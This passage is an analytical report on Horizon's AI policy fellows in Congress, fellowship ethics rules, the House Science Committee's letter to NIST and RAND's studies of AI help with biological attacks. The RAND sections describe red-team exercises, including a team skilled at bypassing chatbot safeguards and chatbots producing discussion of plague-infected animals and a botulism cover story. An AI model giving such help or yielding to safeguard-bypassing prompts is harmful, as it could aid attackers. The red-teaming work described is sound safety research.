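David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more troubled that fellows were paid through an intermediary, Horizon. He thought this suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, also thought lawmakers might not know whose interests were behind the advice.

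Open Philanthropy's public list of the 2022 fellows counts against the charge of masking, but less was public about the money. In October 2023 Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on the fellows since its first grant, because the figure was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon that year became public only in later tax filings. So an outsider in 2023 could identify the fellows but not tell how much Horizon still depended on its first funder. On this evidence, Skaggs was wrong to suspect a disguise but right that disclosure was incomplete.

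### Attention and belief

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network's picture of AI was "almost like a caricature" of the harms people were experiencing and would lead to the wrong laws. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress has a very short attention span for technology and gets "one shot" at a subject before it moves on, so a bill about catastrophe would take the place of one about discrimination. RAND's spokesperson replied, correctly, that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once, but this does not address Venkatasubramanian's concern about legislators.

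His forecast has not held up well, since congressional committees were still approving AI bills in the summer of 2026. But early advice may still have shaped which problems legislators considered serious, which would be a subtler version of the harm he feared.

Raji also described the network's members as "so homogenous in their ideology". The biographies Open Philanthropy published for the class of 2022 are a rough check on this claim. Ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Three had worked at research centres devoted to existential or long-term risks. Another three had backgrounds in algorithmic fairness, bias or AI ethics, and one of these went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which in September 2023 helped hold a Capitol Hill briefing on the civil rights harms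 of existing AI. Of the two fellows in Congress, one came from the chipmaker Nvidia and the other from a firm that helps start-ups sell to the government.

This group was more varied than you would expect from Raji's description. But past employers are a poor guide to people's views, and most of the 2022 class went to think tanks, so we can infer little from the group's variety about the fellows who were advising senators a year later.

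### The August 2022 document

Spokespeople for Open Philanthropy and Horizon said that they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which stated that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also expressed support for "ideological diversity" and stated that candidates were not expected to hold a particular worldview. By the time of Politico's article, the phrase about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

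Read literally, the document does not contradict the denials. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and doubt that AI poses much of it, and a programme can welcome people with that interest without rejecting others. But the group it selects can still be slanted, because an advertisement that mentions the funder's favourite subject will draw more applicants who already care about it, and even a neutral panel would have to choose from that pool.

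The document also fits poorly with Levine's claim of distance, because it defined a desirable candidate partly by Open Philanthropy's interests. Zwetsloot's team may have written it during the trial. The first class was already taking up its posts that summer, so the wording may have applied to the next round of recruitment. Comparing the applicants with the people Horizon selected would show whether beliefs affected selection, but Horizon would have to release the data.

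### What the Intergovernmental Personnel Act permits

Politico attributed the legality of these arrangements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which it said lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". Lazzaro (2023) repeated this explanation in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter, and the Washington Examiner gave a similar one in November 2025. The Act does allow this in executive agencies, but apparently not in congressional offices.

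Under the act, the head of a "Federal agency" may borrow an employee from an eligible outside organisation. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not mention the offices of senators and representatives or the committees of either chamber. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office does not closely resemble the Library of Congress. Unless OPM has made an unusual determination that none of the three articles mentions, fellows like Heinrich's worked under the Senate's own rules, not the IPA.

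The mistake matters because the two sets of rules differ on conflicts of interest. For a fellow at an executive agency, the IPA's main terms are these:

- **Eligible employers.** A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A federal agency certifies that it does.
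- **Length.** The U.S. Code limits an assignment to two years, which the agency head may extend by up to two more.
- **Pay.** The agency may reimburse all, part or none of the salary. In its guidance, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the personnel agency advises that whichever side benefits most should normally bear most of the cost.
- **Ethics.** The U.S. Code treats a borrowed employee as a federal employee for the purposes of the main criminal conflict-of-interest laws and the financial disclosure law.

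One of those criminal laws, section 208 of Title 18, bars employees from working on matters in which they, their close family or an organisation they are connected with have a financial interest. Horizon would count as such an organisation if it employed the fellow. A donor to Horizon is less directly connected to the fellow, and its wish to see AI regulated is not a financial interest. An agency fellow could therefore obey section 208 and still do what Stretton objected to.

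Horizon's programme fits OPM's guidance less well. OPM requires a borrowed employee to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home organisation, and it expects the agreement to guarantee a return to that job or a comparable one. These rules suit a university professor on loan to an agency, but Horizon fellows join in order to be placed, and their ten weeks of part-time training come to only 70 days. OPM also warns agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on IPA assignments or use the programme to help anyone change careers, whereas Zwetsloot has described Horizon's mission as helping people into full-time public service.

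These points do not prove a breach. Horizon may employ its fellows for longer before their placements start, some agency placements may rest on a different legal authority, and the guidance does not stop a former fellow from applying for an advertised post. But they are a stronger criticism of the agency placements than the general complaint that a nonprofit paid the salaries.

### The House and Senate rules

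The House and Senate generally ban private money for official work. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a House commission concluded in 1977 that there should be a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. The House soon extended the ban to free labour, but made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate has a similar exception.

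| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Must primarily educate the fellow | Must primarily educate the fellow; the supervising senator judges whether it does |
| Limit on work | No duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor | No work on issues related to the interests of the funder |
| Public report of pay | None | Source and amount, at the start, every quarter and at the end |
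| Written promise to follow ethics rules | Recommended | Required for full-time service of more than 90 days |

Foundation-paid fellows are a normal part of this system. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021) gives a foundation as its example of an outside sponsor. But the limit on their work is much stricter than press coverage of Horizon suggested. The committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. POGO quoted nearly the same words in 2018, so the restriction was in place when Politico investigated.

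Whether the restriction applied to Horizon's fellows depends on who counts as their funder. If Horizon does, a fellow has little to avoid, because Horizon takes no policy positions. If the committee traces Horizon's money to its source, the primary funders in 2023 were probably Moskovitz and Tuna, since Good Ventures gave it more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. An AI fellow would then have had to stay away from AI safety bills, if "interest" includes a philanthropic cause as well as a financial stake. The wording allows that reading, and Stretton evidently favours it. The critics in Politico's article cited no ruling on the point.

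The answer may have changed since then, because Horizon has found other donors. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures supplied 39 per cent. A further $14 million came through donor-advised funds at National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The educational requirement creates a different problem. Under the Senate's rule, a fellowship must not be mainly a way to perform the office's work. Horizon told the Examiner that it "helps policymakers access deeply needed technical talent", which is a good reason for an office to want a fellow but describes a benefit to the office. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, written testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, Stretton asked why an office would take an expert who could not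 work on the expert's own field. He answered that the purpose was to educate fellows, not to provide Congress with free labour. Few offices seem to use fellows that way, and applying the rule strictly would end most technology fellowships, including those that nobody has accused of serving a donor.

### Disclosure and enforcement

A senator who hosts a fellow must file the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which gives the name and address of the sponsoring organisation and the amount it pays. An older standing order, reproduced in the Senate Manual's *Persons Not Full-Time Employees of Senate*, also requires committees to report monthly on who pays any such outside staff. The supervisor of a Horizon fellow could complete the form by naming Horizon as the sponsor, without naming Horizon's own funders. POGO's *Congress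 (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found the same gap in 2018. One Asian Pacific American institute had correctly named itself as its fellows' sponsor, but its own sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. This defect in the form is the best support for Skaggs's complaint, although Horizon did not create it.

Many offices did not file all the required forms. POGO checked the public lists of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress for about 50 years. Of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, only 30 per cent had both required forms on file. The forms were kept on paper in a Senate office building. The House kept no records of fellows, and the House Ethics Committee concedes in its manual that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are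 not House employees.

The pay threshold for financial disclosure leaves another gap. Senate fellows must file a personal financial disclosure report only if they earn at least 120 per cent of the base rate for a senior federal grade, which came to $132,552 in 2021 and $150,160 in 2025. Horizon usually pays $105,000, so a fellow who came from an AI company would not normally have had to publicly report any shares in it.

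POGO found apparent conflicts more direct than anything Politico reported about Horizon. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee. The fellow worked on an energy bill while the society was lobbying for nuclear provisions that became part of it. The committee's chair thanked the fellow by name when the bill passed. POGO did not accuse the society of planting the fellow, and could not establish which sections of the bill the fellow had worked on.

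POGO had its own fellows in Congress in 2018 and 2019. It published their pay, made them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limited its conversations with them to employment matters. Stretton, who criticises Horizon, therefore accepts outside-paid fellows under conditions that his own organisation was willing to meet. Horizon could fairly easily publish its fellows' pay and limit its conversations with them in the same way. Barring them from work that would benefit Horizon would be very hard, because the programme exists to place AI specialists in offices that deal with AI.

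### Other outside-paid staff

Two months after reporting on Horizon for Politico, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the programme's money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and Open Philanthropy said the same about its role in Horizon.

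Heinrich and Rounds took fellows from both programmes, and Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help it start. Stretton objected again, comparing the arrangement to large banks paying the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. The comparison is stronger here than for Horizon, because the companies funding the AAAS programme would be directly subject to any AI law. Yet the AAAS programme may have had less trouble with the Senate's rule. The industry's 35 per cent share arguably did not make it the primary funder, whereas Horizon probably did have a primary funder in 2023. A rule is badly targeted if it applies more readily to a foundation than to a group of companies with products to sell.

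TechCongress, which has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2016, comes closest to a model that critics accept. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, paid for its launch, but by late 2023 it had gone two years without corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. TechCongress has since made at least a partial exception with a one-time AI safety fellowship in executive agencies. Its regular programme continues, and TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists placements with the Senate homeland security committee and the House foreign affairs committee.

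The nearest precedent in the executive branch involved Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarises an earlier Politico investigation into the White House science office. Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salary of an official who later became the office's chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements with other staff. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Schmidt held stakes in several AI businesses, including a defence contractor, and had chaired the national commission that advised the government to spend more on AI. Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook". The staff placements were similar, but Schmidt's personal investments gave him a more obvious commercial interest in the office's work than Moskovitz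 had in Horizon's, especially as Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

Much of what Politico described was routine. Outside organisations paid hundreds of fellows across the government, the offices hosting them said they were in charge, and the public records were poor. Horizon stood out because one couple with a well-known view of AI had paid for nearly all of its early work, and because its fellows specialised in the subjects on which the couple's foundation was trying to change policy. The foundation also funded RAND and CSET, where other Horizon fellows worked. A senator's office could hear similar concerns from its own fellow and two outside experts without realising that all three shared a funder. That is a sound reason for fuller disclosure, even if all three gave honest advice.

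Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute made a more practical criticism of all these programmes, telling Bordelon that fellows usually leave after a year or two, so Congress never builds up expertise of its own. Moore reported that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third were able to. Horizon appears to have done better at keeping people in the field. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Kosar would presumably welcome that, but it makes matters worse for anyone worried about the funder's influence, because the people the funder helped into government remain there after its payments stop.

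### Fellows and chip export controls

The Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon again in November 2025, in an article on export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It had also placed fellows at the Defense and Commerce Departments, in the White House and at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

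The Examiner's best evidence came from profiles that Horizon had published. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had studied whether they could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. These profiles go further than Politico's evidence from 2023 because they connect named assignments to a policy that the funder's movement favoured, but they do not show that either fellow changed that policy.

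The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and by November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

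This part of the case is weak because national security hawks had their own reasons to restrict chip sales to China, as the Examiner acknowledged. A senator who already held that view might well have asked for a fellow who understood chips, in which case the senator's view would have shaped the choice of fellow. This is consistent with Horizon's reply that hosts entirely determine what fellows do, and with its statement that fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls or of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

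The count of nine and six is good evidence that Horizon was not a partisan operation. It is less useful against the charge critics actually made, because a single-issue, nonpartisan funder would also want fellows on both sides, particularly on chip controls, where Banks and Warren were already working together.

Horizon has since added a programme to which the congressional rules on fellows would barely apply. In May 2026 it was recruiting for a Career Accelerator that offers mentoring, policy training, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant in career development funding, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Participants can use this support to seek internships, fellowships and ordinary full-time jobs. If a Senate office hired a participant onto its own payroll after the outside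 funding had ended, the senator would have no sponsor to report.

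## The House Science Committee's objections to NIST's planned research awards

Although the House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff in 2023, six of its leaders criticized the quality of AI safety research in a letter to NIST director Laurie Locascio on 14 December. The letter was about money that the agency's new AI Safety Institute planned to give to outside researchers. The committee leaders also objected to how NIST seemed to be choosing the recipients.

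### What the six members wrote

Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, led the letter's six signatories. The other four were the senior members from each party on two subcommittees: Mike Collins and Haley Stevens for research and technology, and Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee for investigations and oversight. Three of the six were Democrats, so the letter is hard to read as a partisan attack on President Biden's executive order.

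Committee members applauded NIST's work on trustworthy AI and recalled that the committee had supported it through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science legislation. Their first complaint, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, was that NIST lacked transparency and had not announced a competition for the planned grants.

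The second complaint was about the whole field of AI safety. In passages published by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, the members wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism. They added that its researchers disagreed about scope, taxonomies and definitions. Politico quoted their harsher charge that outside groups routinely "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* reports that the members also objected in the letter to evaluation methods that lack validity, meaning tests that do not measure what they are supposed to measure.

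The committee members asked for a staff briefing on the institute's award process and its use of funds, and they expected NIST to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. They did not ask NIST to cancel anything, but they warned it against rushing, because developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years." This warning conflicted with the White House's executive order, which had given NIST 270 days to write its first guidelines.

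At least one signatory, Foushee, also disliked the field's priorities. At a hearing in October, she had called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction", according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Politico, 30 December 2023). That argument does not appear in the published passages of the letter, which someone who took catastrophic risk very seriously could have signed.

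### The awards that NIST had not announced

The members' letter named no intended recipient. Almost everything known about the planned awards comes from Politico's report on the letter, and the best-sourced part is an account by Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokesperson. Vaughan said that NIST personnel told committee staff on 2 November that the agency intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups. There had been no apparent competition, public posting or notice of funding opportunity. Staff then waited for NIST to mention the plan in public. NIST did not mention it at a listening session about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December, and the members sent their letter on 14 December.

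The evidence that one of the two groups was RAND is weaker. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. Politico's two unnamed sources, who it said both had knowledge of the situation, named RAND. One worked on policy for a large technology company, which might have been glad to see RAND embarrassed because of RAND's part in the order's reporting rules. Nobody has publicly identified the second group.

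A NIST spokesperson said that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support cooperative research, and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST personnel had told the committee on 2 November that they intended to work with RAND. The reply does not contradict Vaughan. NIST may have had two recipients in mind in early November and reconsidered over the next six weeks, perhaps because the committee was asking questions. Or NIST's staff may have described a preference that the committee's staff mistook for a decision.

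An award without a competition would not necessarily have been illegal, because federal grant law encourages competition but does not always require it. NIST also had reasons to hurry. The press release says the executive order established the institute, but the order only gave NIST tasks. Khan (2023), in testimony for the Commerce Department, said Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in November. So NIST was discussing grants almost as soon as the institute existed, and it had a deadline to meet and few staff of its own. An official in that position might well turn to an organisation that already had people working on the subject.

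Choosing RAND would have looked bad whoever its donors were, because it had helped with the order that created this work and NIST would have paid it to do some of the work without asking whether anyone else could do it better. The policy professional who spoke to Politico objected more to the combination of Open Philanthropy's money and the government's. That objection is weaker, since RAND had long received both federal and foundation money. An open competition would have resolved most of the committee's first complaint, even if RAND had won.

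### The footnote about RAND

The letter mentions RAND only in its footnotes. According to Politico, the members listed a recent RAND report on AI and biological weapons there as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

RAND published that report on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. In it, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest studied whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help terrorists plan a biological attack. They used red teams, researchers who played attackers in fictional scenarios. In one scenario a model produced a discussion of how to obtain and distribute animals infected with plague, and in another it generated a cover story for acquiring the bacterium that causes botulism. The models did not produce explicit instructions for making a weapon, according to the summary in Longterm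 Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

But the October report did not determine whether an attacker could have found the same material with a search engine. RAND acknowledged this in its newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), which called the study "preliminary" and said it "remains to be seen" whether existing models added to the threat from harmful information already online.

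The members had picked a fair example, but its main weakness was the missing comparison rather than the lack of academic peer review. Reviewers could not have supplied that comparison, which the team was still working on. RAND could have held back the chatbot excerpts until it had results to publish with them. Instead, it released alarming quotations while Washington was deciding how to regulate AI.

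Others made the same criticism more angrily. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had objected to Open Philanthropy's network in October, told Politico that a study by foundation-funded researchers described "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Politico did not name the study. Two biosecurity researchers, who asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organisations, said they had seen little or no evidence that AI models would significantly raise biological risks.

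Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied in the same article that data on potential catastrophes "is inherently limited because they haven't happened yet" and acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement". His point about data is sound for forecasts of unprecedented events. It applies less to whether a chatbot in 2023 gave better advice than the internet, because researchers could test that and RAND was then doing so.

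### What RAND found in January 2024

The results came out the month after the letter. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared 12 teams of three people. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. The researchers assigned teams to these conditions at random. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

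Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. They scored the plans once, met for two days to argue about the differences, and scored them again. The researchers measured viability as the geometric mean of the two feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is good in only one respect. A plan scoring 3 and 3 and a plan scoring 5 and 1 both average 3, but the first has a viability of 3.0 and the second 2.2.

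| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range the researchers called satisfactory. They concluded that the language models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

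Mouton and colleagues also reprinted the disturbing exchanges about plague and botulism, but now classed them as "unfortunate" rather than harmful, because they generally matched what was already online. In a note, they wrote that one team's experience was similar to Raji's observation about Google, and cited the Politico article in which she made it.

This result is awkward for RAND, given its earlier advocacy. Alstott, who oversaw the research portfolio that included the study, had told senators in September that existing AI could already assist with biological attacks. His claim is consistent with the result if "assist" includes saving an attacker some reading, but the senators probably took him to mean more than that.

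A null result from 12 teams is weak evidence, however. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The top of that range is an improvement of more than a fifth on the internet-only average, so the study could easily have missed a real and worrying effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this problem, estimating that their sample could detect a change of about one point and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. With the usual two-sided test, it would take about sixteen times as many.

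The make-up of the teams seems to have mattered more than the chatbots did. Three extra teams worked on the third scenario, all with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst results in the study. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But the researchers found that this team succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, and that neither the chatbot nor the team's skill at bypassing safeguards had contributed much. The team also finished late and missed the experts' two-day meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best LLM A team.

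In the fourth scenario, one internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise and scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Its low score made the chatbots look more helpful than they were. Without the fourth scenario, the teams with chatbots trail the internet-only teams by about 0.6 points instead of 0.22, so that score cannot explain why the study found no benefit.

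The chatbots' safeguards are a bigger reason for caution. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team told the researchers it had "defaulted to using Google instead". The study tested two products with their makers' restrictions in place, so it did not measure what the underlying models could have answered without them. It also did not include models without safeguards or models retrained for the purpose.

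The RAND study also did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND had overstated its result when it concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, since the researchers had looked only at planning. The criticism is fair, because Mouton and colleagues say in the body of the report that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk, but RAND's summary stated the conclusion more strongly. Walsh's criticism raises the same validity problem as the committee's complaint, but about a reassuring claim instead of an alarming one.

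Later evidence points towards more risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make such weapons. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, tested seven AI agents and found they could begin to operate specialised biological design software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The null result of January 2024 is best read as a finding about two chatbots from the summer of 2023.

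### Whether RAND's review was good enough

RAND's general answer to the charge in the footnote is that it peer-reviews all its research reports. The October 2023 study was published as a research report, so by RAND's account it had passed review. By contrast, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (2025), a working paper by Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, carries a notice that it may not have been formally reviewed.

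Mouton and colleagues named their reviewers in the January report, which shows what such a review involves. Three people provided peer reviews: Li Ang Zhang, who co-directed a computing centre at RAND; Osonde Osoba, who worked on AI at a large social media company and was also an adjunct researcher at RAND; and James Michael Gilmore, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department with no listed tie to RAND. Bruce Hoffman, a Georgetown professor and RAND adjunct, contributed a further detailed review. RAND managers oversaw the process and gave final approval.

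RAND's process meets one of the two standards in the committee's letter. Experts criticised the January report and its authors responded, an exchange the members said was missing from the field. The process does not meet the other standard, academic peer review, in which an editor outside the authors' institution chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish. Judging by the positions listed, none of the four experts was a biologist, which is surprising for a report on biological weapons.

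The reviewers also missed an arithmetic error. The report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 per cent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 per cent. The error does not affect the report's conclusions, and journals also publish similar mistakes.

The study does fairly well on evidence. It had a control group and random assignment, and it published every team's score, so outsiders can recalculate the statistics. It does less well on independence. RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the exercise together and supplied all 45 participants. They also supplied four of the eight experts who scored the plans, and the report does not mention any attempt to hide from the experts which teams had used a chatbot.

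Mouton and colleagues did not name the two chatbots they tested, and they removed the prompts that had got around the chatbots' safeguards. Withholding the prompts was sensible, because publishing a working method for extracting advice on biological weapons would be reckless. They had a weaker reason for withholding the names, which was to avoid giving a misleading impression of particular products, and the omission prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same models. Any agency that funds this kind of research will face the same conflict between openness and safety, and the published passages of the letter contain no guidance for NIST on it.

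The report is least transparent about its funding. On the back page, RAND promises to disclose who funded its published research, but the report's funding note mentions only "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate because of its May 2023 biosecurity gift, but a reader could not learn that from the report. This omission would have supported the committee's concern about transparency better than its footnote about peer review.

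Mouton and colleagues cited the committee's press release twice, both times to support the case for better methods of assessing AI, but did not mention that the committee had used their own earlier report as a bad example. The finding also spread within the movement that AI safety's critics on the committee had in mind. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* is a post on an effective altruism forum whose writer had passed on earlier claims about the danger and thought it important to publicise the negative result. The post is some evidence, though not much, against the charge that the field listens only to itself.

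### What happened to the awards and the institute

By 30 December Politico described RAND as "in the running" for a federal AI safety grant, more tentative wording than its report two weeks earlier that NIST planned to make one. Neither article reports that NIST had awarded any money.

The letter appealed to people who wanted AI policy to focus on present harms. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that it suggested Congress was starting to see "how much measurement matters". In February 2024 the research institute Data & Society opened its advice to NIST, *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), by citing the letter to support the view that AI safety methods "lack scientific validity". That claim is less qualified than the members' complaint that findings were "often" self-referential.

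Meanwhile, in January 2024, Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked the Senate's appropriators for an additional $10 million to set up the institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). All four had hosted Horizon fellows, in Cantwell's case on the committee she chaired. Senators so active on AI would probably have backed the institute even without the foundation's influence.

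The House request is better evidence that the institute had support of its own. On 22 February, Stevens and Obernolte led a letter, which Lofgren also signed, asking for an additional $10 million for the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Three of the six members who had criticised NIST's plans in December were therefore asking for more money for the institute ten weeks later, so they evidently objected to how it might spend its funds and not to its existence. In March, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute.

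VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in March 2024 that NIST employees were also angry about the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute. Some had threatened to resign, fearing that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo reportedly chose him directly, and one source complained that the choice had gone ahead without staff knowing. This complaint resembles the committee's, since both came from people who expected NIST to follow an open procedure and believed that someone had already made the decision.

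VentureBeat based its report of a revolt on at least two anonymous people, whom it described as having direct knowledge of the situation, and did not establish how many employees felt this way. When the appointment became official in April, Ars Technica treated the staff opposition as rumour, in a passage that Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes. By then, the Daily Beast had called the opposition a "mutiny" and presented it and RAND's part in the executive order as signs of a single pattern of influence. No public evidence shows that RAND or Open Philanthropy had any role in choosing Christiano.

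Christiano had strong credentials for the job. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, reproduced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also launched a project to have outsiders evaluate advanced models, which was similar to the institute's own work. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the executive order had assigned to NIST.

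That defence addresses doubts about competence, but the employees were reportedly worried about belief. The order had already told NIST to work on catastrophic misuse, so it would have been odd to put an expert who thought such risks negligible in charge of studying them. The better safeguard would have been the outside scrutiny of the institute's methods that the committee asked for, since it would catch a biased test whatever its author believed.

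Support for the institute outlasted the administration that created it. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to give it a larger role in assessing Chinese AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025). Arguments about who should run it have also continued. In August 2026, Khanna (2026) wrote to the department about the institute's successor, CAISI, citing reports that the Trump administration had dismissed a former Anthropic researcher from the top post in April and that the head of the agency had resigned in July.

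## Senator Cruz's case that industry shaped policy from inside government

In 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked who was doing federal agencies' AI work and who was paying them. He suspected that technology companies had placed their own people in the Biden administration. Republicans were then in the Senate minority, so he could request documents but not compel anyone to produce them.

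### The July 2024 letters

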